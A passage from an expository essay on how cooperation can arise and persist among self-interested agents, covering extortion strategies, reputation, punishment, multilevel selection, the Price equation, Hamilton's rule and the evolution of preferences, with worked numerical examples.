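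The evidence from human players is mixed. In the experiment in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players did. People held back some of their cooperation, which lowered their own payoffs but lowered the extortioner's more. In contrast, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports the result stated in its title.

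Extortioners who could recognise one another would be more dangerous. Adami and Hintze considered players who carry a tag, cooperate with others who carry it and exploit everyone else. Against unconditional defectors, they win if they start with more than 20% of the population. If their rivals also learn to recognise their own kind, the tagged players need more than 69%. Outsiders may also copy the tag. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies and found that those best at resisting invaders identified their own type by a sequence of moves, a kind of handshake. A cartel inside a cooperative society could therefore use the same device that holds the society together. These calculations would change again if agents could read one another's motives directly.

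### Reputation

When agents have reputations, cheating someone they will never meet again can still lose them future partners. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 3, and agents help anyone they have not heard is a cheat. An agent that gives and receives help once per round gains 2. If a share *q* of potential helpers have heard that an agent never helps, that agent averages 3(1 − *q*) per round, so helping is the better strategy when *q* is above one third. In general, *q* must exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

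Reputation lets cooperation extend well beyond pairs who meet often, provided that information about past conduct spreads. Egoists may be poor at supplying this information, because they gain little from reporting a cheat honestly but do gain from spreading false reports about competitors. Records can also mislead when they leave out the reasons for an act. If an honest agent refuses to help a known cheat, an observer who counts only refusals will classify both as cheats.

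An agent can also escape a bad reputation if it can easily take a new name or send a copy with no history, which could become a serious problem for software minds. Others can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers until they prove themselves through some sacrifice, but honest newcomers must then make that sacrifice too. Powers and Lehmann extend their doubts about large groups to reputation, because people have less information about each person's past conduct as the group grows.

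### Punishment and who pays for it

Group members who respond to a free rider by withholding their own contributions hurt everyone in the group. They can avoid this if they can penalise the free rider directly. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, tested whether people would do so at their own expense. They gave each member of a four-person group 20 units of money. Each unit contributed to a common project returned 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 units while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In one condition, members could then see what each of the others had contributed and pay to punish them, with each unit spent taking three from the target. The groups changed between rounds so that nobody met the same person twice.

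Without punishment, average contributions started at slightly more than half of the endowment and declined, whereas with punishment they started near 60% and rose. The prospect of punishment raised contributions from the first round, before anyone had been punished.

This result only partly supports the case for self-interest. The contributors may have been acting selfishly, since contributing was cheaper than being fined. But the punishers paid to improve the behaviour of people they would never meet again. Strict egoists would have kept their money, and once everyone knew that, the threat of fines would have stopped working.

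Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors provides a public good, so a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others does better than one who punishes. Sometimes a punisher gains at least as much as they give up. In the five-player game above, an agent who gives up 5 to make one free rider contribute gets back 6 in the next round. But each member would rather somebody else gave up the 5, and Henrich and Boyd cite an earlier result that this kind of profitable punishment cannot rise above a modest frequency.

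*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) examined one solution, which is to punish those who fail to punish as well. As "anything else" suggests, this rule can sustain a wasteful custom just as well as a useful public good. Imagine a group of 20 with a custom that costs each member 10 units per round and benefits nobody. Every member fines anyone who breaks the custom 1 unit, and also fines anyone who fails to join in the fining. Someone who abandons the custom saves 10 units but loses 19 in fines from the others. Nobody abandons it, so the fines cost almost nothing to maintain, and each member keeps wasting 10 units every round. A society of egoists might therefore last for a very long time even though life in it is miserable.

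Punishment like this is also hard to introduce, because the first punisher in a group of 20 faces 19 offenders alone. Earlier models had everyone punish independently, but Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observed that people tend to punish free riders together, and do so when it is worthwhile. In their model, as Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters* explains, members punish only when enough others are willing, and each loses less as more join in. If imposing a penalty takes 6 units of payoff, a lone punisher loses all 6, while twelve punishers lose half a unit each. When a group has too few willing punishers, they lose little because they don't act.

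Researchers still dispute whether individual advantage is enough to explain all this. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, relied on competition between groups. They argued that contributors give up the same amount however few free riders there are, but punishers give up little when there is hardly anyone left to punish, so weak selection between groups can preserve punishment. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argued that punishment can support cooperation without competition between groups.

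Selfish agents could also hire an enforcer. Suppose 100 agents each pay 1 unit a year to an enforcer who fines free riders 5 units and also fines anyone who misses a payment. Each agent then does better to pay. An advantage over private punishment is that agents who don't contribute to enforcement can be identified even in years when there is nobody to punish. The disadvantages are that the agents must pay in those years too and that the enforcer has its own interests. An enforcer strong enough to fine anyone could also rob them, and a world government would be the extreme case.

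### What great power does to the bargain

The analysis so far assumes that all agents have equally much to lose. But some individuals in the societies under discussion have enormous personal resources and could make for themselves much of what others get by trading. Such an agent has a higher payoff without cooperation, *P*. If *P* rises from 1 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*) rises from 0.5 to 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, so the agent must expect five rounds instead of two for cooperation to be worthwhile. If *P* reaches 3, the threshold is 1, and cooperation fails however long the agents live, because no partnership is certain to last forever.

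This assumes that the partners split the reward equally. They could instead give the powerful agent a larger share of the 6 units that they produce together. A larger share makes the powerful agent readier to cooperate and the weaker one less ready. The best compromise is the share at which both have the same threshold. If the temptation stays at 5 for both and the weaker agent still gets 1 without cooperation, that common threshold is 4 ÷ (9 − *P*):

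| Powerful agent's payoff without cooperation | Threshold with equal shares | Threshold with adjusted shares | Adjusted shares (powerful, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | Not possible | 0.67 | 3.7, 2.3 |
| 4 | Not possible | 0.80 | 4.2, 1.8 |

Inequality therefore need not end cooperation as long as the parties can renegotiate and produce more together than apart, but it does change what kind of society lasts. The weaker agent in the last row gets less than half of what the powerful one gets for the same cooperative act, and accepts because it would otherwise get only 1. At a payoff of 5, the two agents have nothing left to bargain over. An agent that can take what it wants may be in that position from the start.

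Power also weakens the forces that made extortion fail. Selection removed extortioners in large populations of similar agents, but a world dominated by three or four powerful agents is closer to the very small populations in which Stewart and Plotkin saw extortion thrive. Success in such a world may depend on outdoing a rival, and *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports an experiment in which rewards of this sort made extortioners harder to discipline. Fines also deter less if they are small compared with the offender's gains. Weaker agents can still act together, as in the model of coordinated punishment, and a hundred trading partners who leave together may reduce a powerful agent's payoff far more than any one of them could. Whether that is enough depends on how much the powerful agent needs trade.

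### Selection for evading norms

Everything above assumes that agents usually notice defection. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that norms restrain selfish competition as much as they appear to. In his account, early humans had norms that required sharing and prohibited hitting, threatening, bragging and forming factions, which limited the worst conflicts within a group. But he thinks selection acted more strongly on what people did covertly, and that foragers became cleverer mostly by learning to look as if they served the whole group while they conspired with allies for their own advantage.

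The better agents are at hiding defection, the higher *w* must be to sustain cooperation. Suppose a defection is discovered with probability *q*, and that discovery brings permanent retaliation while an undiscovered defection has no consequence. Defecting once gains *T* − *R* but risks losing *R* − *P* in every later round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation holds only if *w* is at least 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). If detection is certain, this is the familiar 0.5. An agent caught one time in ten will cooperate only if *w* is at least about 0.91, and for one caught one time in a hundred the threshold is about 0.99. Since the evader earns more than its honest neighbours, others who can learn the skill will copy it.

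Hanson's account is a broad reading of history, and he doesn't measure how much of human intelligence came from intrigue and how much from other activities, such as hunting or teaching. Evasion can also spread only so far, because it depends on others cooperating. An evader in a population of evaders has little to steal, and as losses mount, people have more reason to get better at detecting evasion. If deceit always benefited the deceiver, we would expect people without scruples to be much more common than they are. Even so, his argument gives reason for concern about a society whose only safeguard is the fear of being caught. An arms race between evasion and detection might destroy the cooperation that made self-interested agents prosperous, even though the agents themselves would survive.

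## Selection between groups

Reciprocity, reputation and punishment sustain cooperation by making it benefit the cooperator. Selection between groups can preserve help that leaves the helper worse off overall, because groups with more helpers may grow faster, split more often or defeat their neighbours. Such selection is the most likely way for biological altruists to displace self-interested agents, if they ever do.

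In an early version of the idea, now discredited, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in the 1960s that cooperation evolves because cooperative groups are fitter than selfish ones. As *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* points out, this neglects competition inside each group, where members who don't cooperate do better. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, describe the resulting puzzle: selection among individuals should at first sight eliminate help that reduces the helper's own fitness, yet such help is widespread in nature. Multilevel selection, which acts both among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves, offers a solution. Caleiro quotes a well-known summary by David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Both statements can be true at once, so whether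 altruism spreads depends on which effect is larger.

### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 members, and altruists make up 80% of A and 20% of B. Each member's fitness is 1 plus the proportion of altruists in their group, minus 0.2 if the member is an altruist.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
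| Fitness of an altruist | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 on average |
| Fitness of a free rider | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
| Altruists one generation later | 128 of 164 (78.0%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) |

Free riders do better than altruists in both groups, so the altruists' share falls in each. But their share of the whole population rises, because most altruists live in group A, which grows by 64%, while group B grows by only 16%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

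An equation that George Price found, now called the Price equation, separates the two effects. For groups that start at the same size, it reads

average fitness × change in the overall share = covariance between a group's share and its fitness + average of (group fitness × change in the share inside the group).

The first term on the right measures selection between groups. Group A's share of altruists is 0.3 above the average, and its fitness, 1.64, is 0.24 above the average of 1.4. Group B is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. The second term measures selection within groups. The share of altruists falls by 0.0195 in group A and by 0.0276 in group B. Multiplying each change by the group's fitness, 1.64 for A and 1.16 for B, gives −0.032 in both cases, so their average is also −0.032. The two terms add to 0.040, and dividing by the average fitness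 of 1.4 gives a rise of 0.029 in the overall share of altruists, from 50% to 52.9%.

### Hamilton's rule from the same numbers

Each altruist adds 0.01 to the fitness of each of the group's 100 members, for a total of *b* = 1, and gives up *c* = 0.2 in fitness. A group with a share *p* of altruists has an average fitness of 1 + (*b* − *c*)*p*, so the between-group term equals (*b* − *c*) times the variance of *p* between groups. That variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so the term is 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, as before.

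Inside a group, the loss is *c* × *p*(1 − *p*). Both groups have *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16, which gives the loss of 0.032. Adding the two terms gives

(*b* − *c*) × 0.09 − *c* × 0.16 = *b* × 0.09 − *c* × 0.25.

Altruism therefore spreads if (0.09 ÷ 0.25) × *b* is greater than *c*. This is Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, named after the biologist William Hamilton. Here the rule holds because *r* is 0.36, which is greater than the *c*/*b* ratio of 0.2.

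*r* measures assortment, the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. In this example, an altruist's group is 68% altruists on average and a free rider's is 32%, so *r* is the difference, 0.36. Biologists call *r* relatedness because altruists usually end up together through common descent, but the arithmetic would be the same if they had chosen each other.

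Assortment can also favor contributing in the earlier five-player public goods game. A contributor loses 4 and gives the other players 24 in total, so contributing spreads if assortment exceeds one sixth.

### Why the gain fades

The altruists' gain in the two-group example is temporary if the groups never mix. The overall share of altruists rises for five generations and peaks at about 60%. By then nearly everyone belongs to group A, so selection between groups has little variation to act on, while free riders continue to spread inside group A. Altruists lose their majority after 11 generations and make up less than 10% of the population after 24.

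Altruism keeps spreading only if something makes the groups differ again. If the groups dissolve each generation and their members form new ones with the same assortment of 0.36, altruists gain every generation until they have taken over. If the members instead form new groups of 100 at random, chance differences give an *r* of only about 0.01, and altruists decline from the start. With random grouping, altruists spread only in groups of fewer than five, where each altruist gets back more than 0.2 from its own contribution, so helping is no longer a sacrifice.

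Groups can stay different from one another for several reasons. A new group may have only a few founders, who happen to be alike. Members may leave a group with too many free riders, if better groups will take them. Cultural differences also survive migration more easily than genetic ones, because newcomers often adopt local customs, such as contributing to the group, but keep their genes.

In a model with selection at both levels, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* finds that the appearance of cheaters can help cooperators survive in the long term and is sometimes essential to their survival. The survival of free riders in such a population therefore need not mean that cooperation is failing.

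### The number and size of groups

The strength of selection between groups depends on how many groups there are and how large they are. Traulsen and Nowak (2006) studied this with a deliberately simple model in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the offspring joins its parent's group. When a group exceeds its maximum size *n*, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and another group, chosen at random, disappears, so the number of groups never exceeds *m*.

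Free riders reproduce faster inside a group, but groups of altruists fill up and split sooner. A single altruist has a better chance of taking over the whole population than a mutant with no effect on fitness if

*b* ÷ *c* > 1 + *n* ÷ *m*.

A rough argument gives the condition above. The altruist's descendants must first take over their own group despite a disadvantage of *c*, which lowers their chances by an amount proportional to the group's size *n*. Groups descended from theirs must then replace the others, with an advantage of *b* − *c*, which raises their chances by an amount proportional to the number of groups *m*. Selection favors altruism overall if (*b* − *c*)*m* exceeds *cn*, which rearranges to that condition.

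The condition assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, that *n* and *m* are both large, that nobody migrates, and that groups split so rarely that each one consists entirely of altruists or entirely of free riders by the time it does. Some figures show what happens as groups become larger or fewer:

| Groups | Members in each | *b* ÷ *c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.05 |
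| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 101 |
| 200 | 40 million | 200,001 |

The last row divides today's eight billion people among about 200 nations. It shows how little this process can help a large population divided into only a few groups, though the figure is not an estimate, because nations do not multiply by splitting as the model assumes. For a fixed total population, halving the number of groups doubles their size and so quadruples *n* ÷ *m*.

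Migration makes the condition stricter. If an offspring moves to another group with probability λ and a full group splits with probability *q*, the right-hand side increases by λ ÷ *q*. For example, if one offspring in 100 migrates and a full group splits one time in 1,000, the threshold for 100 groups of 100 rises from 2 to 12. Easy movement between future societies would therefore weaken selection between them, unless newcomers took on local ways.

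### The objection from kin selection

Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to share the helper's genes. Many biologists hold that group selection is the same process. Traulsen and Nowak doubted this and challenged kin-selection theorists to derive their result. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived it in *Group selection and kin selection*.

They used Hamilton's method, which adds up the effects of different actors on an individual's fitness, weighting each by relatedness. Within a group, only the fitness an altruist gives up affects its chances, so selection works against it. Between groups, relatedness is 1, its maximum, because groups split so rarely that all the members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time the group competes with others. Combining these effects gives exactly Traulsen and Nowak's condition.

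Lehmann and colleagues then built a more conventional model, in which all adults reproduce at the same time and then die. The ratio of benefit to cost must again exceed 1 + *n* ÷ *m* plus a migration term, which is now 2*n*λ. With 100 groups of 100 and a migration rate of 1%, benefits must exceed four times the cost. They concluded that talk of a separate mechanism "will only bring confusion" to a subject that had been rather clear 20 years before.

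One reply is that if each description can be translated into the other, neither has refuted the other. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* treats kin selection and modern group selection as equivalent. Martins and Nomura therefore look beyond the mathematics to the research questions that group selection theory helps to answer. Another reply is that members of a nation or religion may share norms without sharing recent ancestors, so "kin" is an awkward word for what unites them. Lehmann and colleagues themselves note that Hamilton's method also applies to unrelated individuals.

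The dispute matters less for forecasting than its intensity suggests, because both sides agree about when altruism spreads. Lehmann and colleagues point out that relatedness within groups falls as the number of groups falls, since members of different groups are then more likely to share ancestors too. They also note that helping evolves in these models because whole groups compete with one another. If relatives stay close together and compete individually for the same local resources, one relative's gain is partly another's loss. When generations do not overlap, this can completely cancel the benefit of helping. A clan whose members support each other but bid against each other for the same land may face this problem.

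### Evidence from human groups

Biologists have generally thought that selection between groups is too weak to matter in most species, because migration quickly erases the genetic differences between neighbouring groups. Humans may be an exception, since they wage organised war. The biologist Alexander, in *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society*, argues that people became their own "principal hostile force of nature", and that competition between groups drove both the growth of societies and the cooperation inside them. He writes that most anthropologists now accept that killing was more common in pre-industrial societies than it is today, with 20–30% of men killed by other people. These figures include men killed by neighbours in private quarrels, so they do not directly measure selection between groups.

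In 2006 the economist Samuel Bowles tried to establish whether the process was strong enough. He used genetic data from hunter-gatherers to estimate how much ancestral groups had differed, and arrived at an *r* of about 0.08. At that value, Hamilton's rule requires a benefit more than 12 times the cost. Bowles argued that lethal competition between groups could produce a benefit that large, since a group that lost might lose everything. He also stressed that customs such as monogamy and sharing food beyond the family lower the altruist's relative cost, because they reduce differences in reproductive success within a group. In the two-group example, cutting that cost from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the within-group loss to 0.016 and raises the between-group gain from 0.072 to 0.081.

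In 2009 Bowles combined archaeological evidence on causes of death with reports on more recent hunter-gatherers. War accounted for about 14% of adult deaths in his data. He calculated that this was enough for altruism to spread even when it was quite harmful to the altruist, if groups with more altruists were more likely to win wars. He assumed that altruists gave their groups this advantage, which can't be confirmed from skeletons. The sample is also small, and it is hard to know how well the surviving sites represent the many thousands of years from which few remains survive.

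Selection between groups can act on customs instead of genes. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined reports of warfare in New Guinea and found that 1.6% to 31.3% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. Many members of defeated groups survived and joined other groups. They took their genes with them, which would undermine genetic selection, but cultural selection can still work if survivors adopt their hosts' customs. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a single custom that benefited the group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

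A simple calculation shows why a useful custom takes so long to spread when groups without it must die out first. Suppose that groups with the custom never disappear, that a fixed percentage of the other groups disappears in each 25-year generation, and that the surviving groups, with and without the custom, replace them in proportion to their numbers. If 10% of the groups without the custom disappear each generation, it takes about 42 generations, or just over 1,000 years, to spread from 10% to 90% of all groups. At 31.3% it takes about 300 years, and at 1.6% about 6,800. Customs could spread much faster if groups copied successful neighbours, because no group would have to die out first.

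More recently, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, mention gangs of lobster fishermen whose fierce rivalry seems to have produced cooperation within each gang. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for this kind of cultural evolution comes from case studies, with few quantitative tests. There is a reasonable case that competition between groups helped shape human cooperation, but the evidence doesn't establish how large its role was.

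The cooperation that competition favours also has a limited range. Alexander argues that affection and loyalty within groups may have evolved partly because they help groups defeat their rivals. He opens with a remark by Robert Bigelow: "A hydrogen bomb is an example of mankind's enormous capacity for friendly cooperation."

### What rivalry would do to a society of egoists

A society of self-interested agents that has neighbours would face selection between groups, but it would not necessarily lose. This selection depends on what a group achieves, whatever its members' motives. Egoists with good contracts and a reliable enforcer may produce as much as altruists do, in which case the altruists' society has no advantage.

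Enforcement could put a society of egoists at a disadvantage against a society of altruists. Suppose the two start at the same size, the egoists spend 1% of their output on monitoring and fines that the altruists do not need, and each society's growth factor per generation is proportional to the output that remains. After 500 generations, the altruists would outnumber the egoists by about 150 to one. But the altruists gain this advantage by going without safeguards, which leaves them open to free riders from within. The long-run winner may be a society that combines some altruism with some enforcement, as existing human societies do.

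How strongly selection acts between groups also depends on how much agents gain from their group. Individuals with great personal power may get most of what they want by themselves. The benefit *b* is then small, and groups with many altruists do hardly better than groups with none. Such power could protect egoists from selection between groups, except where survival depends on something no individual can supply, such as defence against an organised attack.

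### A single global society

Selection between groups stops if there is only one group. If the two groups in the example merge into one population of 200, half of them altruists, and the payoffs stay the same, every altruist has a fitness of 1.3 and every free rider 1.5. The altruists' share then falls from 50% to 46.4% in one generation, whereas it rose to 52.9% when the population was divided. The between-group term of the Price equation is zero because there is no variation between groups.

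Waring and colleagues consider the lack of competing planetary societies a serious obstacle to global cooperation, and call it the population structure problem. They begin from the hypothesis that competition between groups has driven human evolution towards larger, more cooperative societies with ever more control over their environment. Rules for managing a resource tend to appear only after a society has grown to the resource's scale. For example, a nation can usually enforce fines for pollution within its borders better than nations can enforce them on each other. Managing a whole planet would therefore seem to require planetary institutions. But selection could improve such institutions only if there were many planetary societies, some of which did better than others, and humanity has only one planet.

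In the meantime, competition among existing groups can push the other way. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, with a turnover of roughly 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies, with an average life of less than 20 years. They expect companies to evolve much faster. Since companies need not hold territory, selection among them should favour acquiring energy and resources regardless of the harm done elsewhere, while nations have some reason to preserve the resources inside their borders. In their data, more developed countries emit more carbon per person, and corporations with higher revenues emit more in total. They take this as a sign that selection probably favours higher emissions among both nations and companies, but these correlations don't show that emitting more makes a group more likely to survive or be imitated.

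Waring and colleagues describe two possible paths for the future. On one, societies voluntarily extend their cooperation until they can manage shared problems. On the other, competition for resources selects for more aggressive groups, which makes competition fiercer and could end in mutual destruction in the very distant future. They think evolution favours the second path, but say there isn't enough evidence to judge how realistic it is.

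Selection between planetary societies cannot build global cooperation on one planet, but people can build institutions without it. Waring and colleagues note that existing models leave out foresight, and that countries have already made agreements such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Solving climate change also takes much less cooperation than an ant colony does. Still, Alexander finds no evidence that humans have ever behaved as a single cooperative population, and the closest symbolic example he finds is the International Olympic Committee, which organises competition among nations.

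If a society of self-interested agents is the only society, no more cooperative rival can displace it, and it could tolerate a great deal of waste. But competition from outside will not correct its failures either. If evasion slowly defeats enforcement, the whole society declines at once, and no healthier society remains to replace it or serve as a model. Settlement of other planets could restore a population of separate societies, and Waring and colleagues accept that selection might then produce good planetary institutions, though not in the foreseeable future.

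### Caleiro's case for altruism on cosmic timescales

Caleiro argues that altruism can keep growing in scale and last on cosmic timescales, starting from competition between groups. He distinguishes four kinds of inheritance: genes, chemical changes that affect how genes work, changes to the environment, and culture. Selection can act at several levels in each of them, from a single gene or idea up to a religion or a state.

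On this view, altruism grows as larger units of selection emerge. Members help and depend on each other more, and eventually a group may act as one individual. Helping within the group then resembles the cooperation of organs in a body, but the group itself can behave altruistically towards others of its own size. Caleiro regards some religious groups as superorganisms, meaning that their members serve the group so fully that it acts as one individual. He points to their specialised roles, such as a celibate priesthood, and to the boundaries between members and outsiders. Christianity and Islam show that such groups can be very large.

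The argument from selection between groups depends on rivalry. Religions compete for converts and descendants, and Caleiro notes that many accounts of altruism treat conflict between entities as the cause of cooperation within them. He also argues that some inherited things, such as an altered landscape, do not copy themselves as genes do, so altruism that spreads through them needs no special explanation. But if helping puts helpers at a disadvantage to non-helpers, their number will tend to fall however the behaviour is passed on, unless something such as assortment or enforcement offsets the disadvantage.

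Like Bostrom, Caleiro expects competition in the far future to destroy much of what people value unless an altruistic group or a singleton contains it. He thinks only two outcomes are stable in the very long run: extinction, and evolution that some controlling power steers or stops.

His argument therefore does not supply the missing selection between groups. He explains the growth of altruism by competition, but his account of how it lasts requires competition to end. The evidence from religions does not show that altruism can last without competition, because religions have always had rivals. His chapter on the far future contains no model in which altruists resist free riders after rivalry has ended. Whether altruism survives then depends on what the controlling power wants and how well it can control its own goals and its subjects.

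Caleiro claims only that a stable altruistic future is possible and that a path leads to it. He writes that the process "is not automatic", and that altruism is only one of the states into which the future might settle. A power that rewarded help and punished free riding effectively enough could make both claims true, at least for altruism in his sense of actions that benefit others. But if helpers do better than free riders under such a power, helping no longer lowers their fitness, so it is no longer biological altruism. Self-interested agents would help for the reward, and they could make up that society as easily as altruists could.

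## Selection on what agents want

In the models of cooperation so far, each type follows a fixed rule of behaviour, such as contributing or retaliating. People choose what to do based on what they want, and future agents probably will too, so selection can also make some wants more common than others.

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a model of this process in 1992, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. The model distinguishes an agent's utility, which is what it values, from its material payoff, which makes its type multiply. In the short run, preferences are fixed, and each agent does what best serves its own preferences, given what it expects others to do. In the long run, preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, recount that the players in Güth and Yaari's original example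 knew each other's preferences, and that a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

Every agent in such a model is rational, meaning that it pursues its preferences consistently, but it need not be selfish. Somebody who never cheats because they hate cheating is as rational as somebody who cheats whenever they would gain from it. In this literature, a selfish agent is one whose utility equals its own material payoff. This is the definition most favorable to egoism, because such an agent wants exactly what makes its type multiply. A childless couple who spend their money on travel may also be pursuing their own interests, but their type would multiply less.

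An agent that wants something other than material payoff can earn more of it than an agent that aims at it directly, because people often treat an agent according to what they think it wants. If others' behaviour were fixed, no agent could earn more than one that aims directly at material payoff.

### A conscience as a commitment

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of a blush. Blushing when telling a lie is embarrassing, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when a deal requires trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two people who can see that neither would cheat earn 3 each. An egoist whom nobody trusts earns 1. He may understand this and promise to cooperate, but everyone knows he will prefer 5 to 3 when the time comes. Unlike reciprocity, a visible conscience works even if the partners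 will never meet again.

Signals of honesty are vulnerable to mimics, who look honest but cheat. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes an argument by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that successful signals attract mimics, who make the signals less informative, so new signals and new mimics may follow each other in an endless cycle.

A simple calculation shows roughly how small the payoff loss from detection must be. Suppose mimics look exactly like honest agents unless somebody gives up *d* in payoff to check them, and checks are never wrong. Honest agents defect against mimics they have found out and cooperate with everyone else. If a share *h* of the population is honest, an honest agent who checks every partner earns 3*h* + (1 − *h*) − *d*, or 1 + 2*h* − *d*. An honest agent who never checks earns 3*h*. A mimic earns 1 if all honest agents check.

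Checkers therefore do better than mimics if *d* is below 2*h*, and better than blind trusters if *d* is below 1 − *h*. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is less than two thirds. When *d* is 0.1, honest agents spread whenever they make up between 5% and 90% of the population. Above 90%, checkers do worse than blind trusters, so honest agents stop checking and mimics spread again. Honest agents therefore survive alongside a minority of mimics. If *d* is more than two thirds, honest agents decline whatever their share.

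The effort that checking takes will not stay constant, though. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models agents whose abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve together with their preferences.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Suppose everyone is an egoist, and everyone can see what everyone else wants. A few newcomers appear who value mutual cooperation more than successful cheating. They defect against egoists and get 1, as egoists do against each other, but they can cooperate with other newcomers and get 3. If they make up 1% of the population, they average 1.02 while the egoists average 1, so they spread. If preferences are hidden, a newcomer has to assume that its partner is almost certainly an egoist, so it defects like everyone else and gains no advantage.

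Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this dependence in general in 2007. According to the summary in Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), only efficient outcomes can survive when preferences are perfectly visible, whereas self-interested behaviour becomes robust when they are completely hidden. An outcome is efficient in this sense if the players could not all do better by switching together to another shared strategy. Efficiency is still necessary when preferences are almost perfectly visible, and self-interest is still necessary when they are almost completely hidden.

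Visible preferences can also reward aggression. Alger and Weibull's survey describes a contest in which two fighters get −1 each and two who yield get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. Egoists who meet each other fight two thirds of the time and average about 0.67. If agents known to always fight join the population, egoists yield to them, since 0 is better than −1, so a rare fighter earns close to 4. Fighters spread until they are 10 in 13 of the population. Egoists survive, but both types then average only about 0.15.

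The form of the interaction also affects which preferences selection favours. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) showed that in almost every game, and for almost every way of departing from a player's true payoffs, some amount of departure brings an advantage. According to the survey, when preferences are visible and partners meet at random, selection favours some altruism if more effort by one partner makes the other's effort more productive, as in hunting big game. This is because a known altruist induces partners to work harder. If one partner's effort makes the other's less productive, as when gatherers compete for scarce food, selection favours spite.

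### Alger and Weibull's theorem

Most of the time, people cannot see exactly what a partner wants. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences prevail when they are private but agents may meet their own type more often than chance would have it. They allowed almost any preferences to appear as mutants, including altruism, a dislike of inequality and attachment to a particular action. The preferences that came out of the mathematics have the form

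utility = (1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's own material payoff if it does *x* and its partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what it would get if its partner also did *x*. The number *k*, which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, runs from 0 to 1. An agent with *k* = 0 is a pure egoist, while one with *k* = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, which resembles Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could want everybody to follow.

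By the theorem, the stable value of *k* equals the degree of assortment. Agents with this *k* resist every rare type that would behave differently, if they always have a single best response. A type is unstable if it behaves differently from these agents and has only one way of behaving among its own kind.

Suppose a few mutants who do *y* enter a population that does *x*, and assortment is *r*. While the mutants are very rare, each one meets another mutant with probability *r* and a resident otherwise. Its average material payoff is therefore (1 − *r*) × π(*y*, *x*) + *r* × π(*y*, *y*). This equals the utility that a resident with *k* = *r* attaches to doing *y*. The residents have already chosen the action that maximises this utility, even if they know nothing about mutants or assortment, so a mutant can at best equal them.

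### The donation game

Suppose an agent can give up *c* so that its partner gains *b*. If it helps, the selfish part of its utility falls by (1 − *k*)*c*, whatever the partner does. The moral part rises from 0 to *k*(*b* − *c*), since the agent considers what would happen if both helped. The overall change is

*k*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *k*)*c* = *kb* − *c*.

Such an agent therefore helps exactly when *kb* exceeds *c*. When *k* equals assortment, this is Hamilton's rule again, now applied to the choices of rational agents. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the agent helps when *k* exceeds one third. Full siblings, with assortment of one half, would help each other, but half-siblings, with one quarter, would not.

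In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation increases gradually with *k*. Agents always defect if *k* is at most one quarter and always cooperate if it is at least two thirds. Between those values they randomise, and at *k* = 0.5 they cooperate two thirds of the time.

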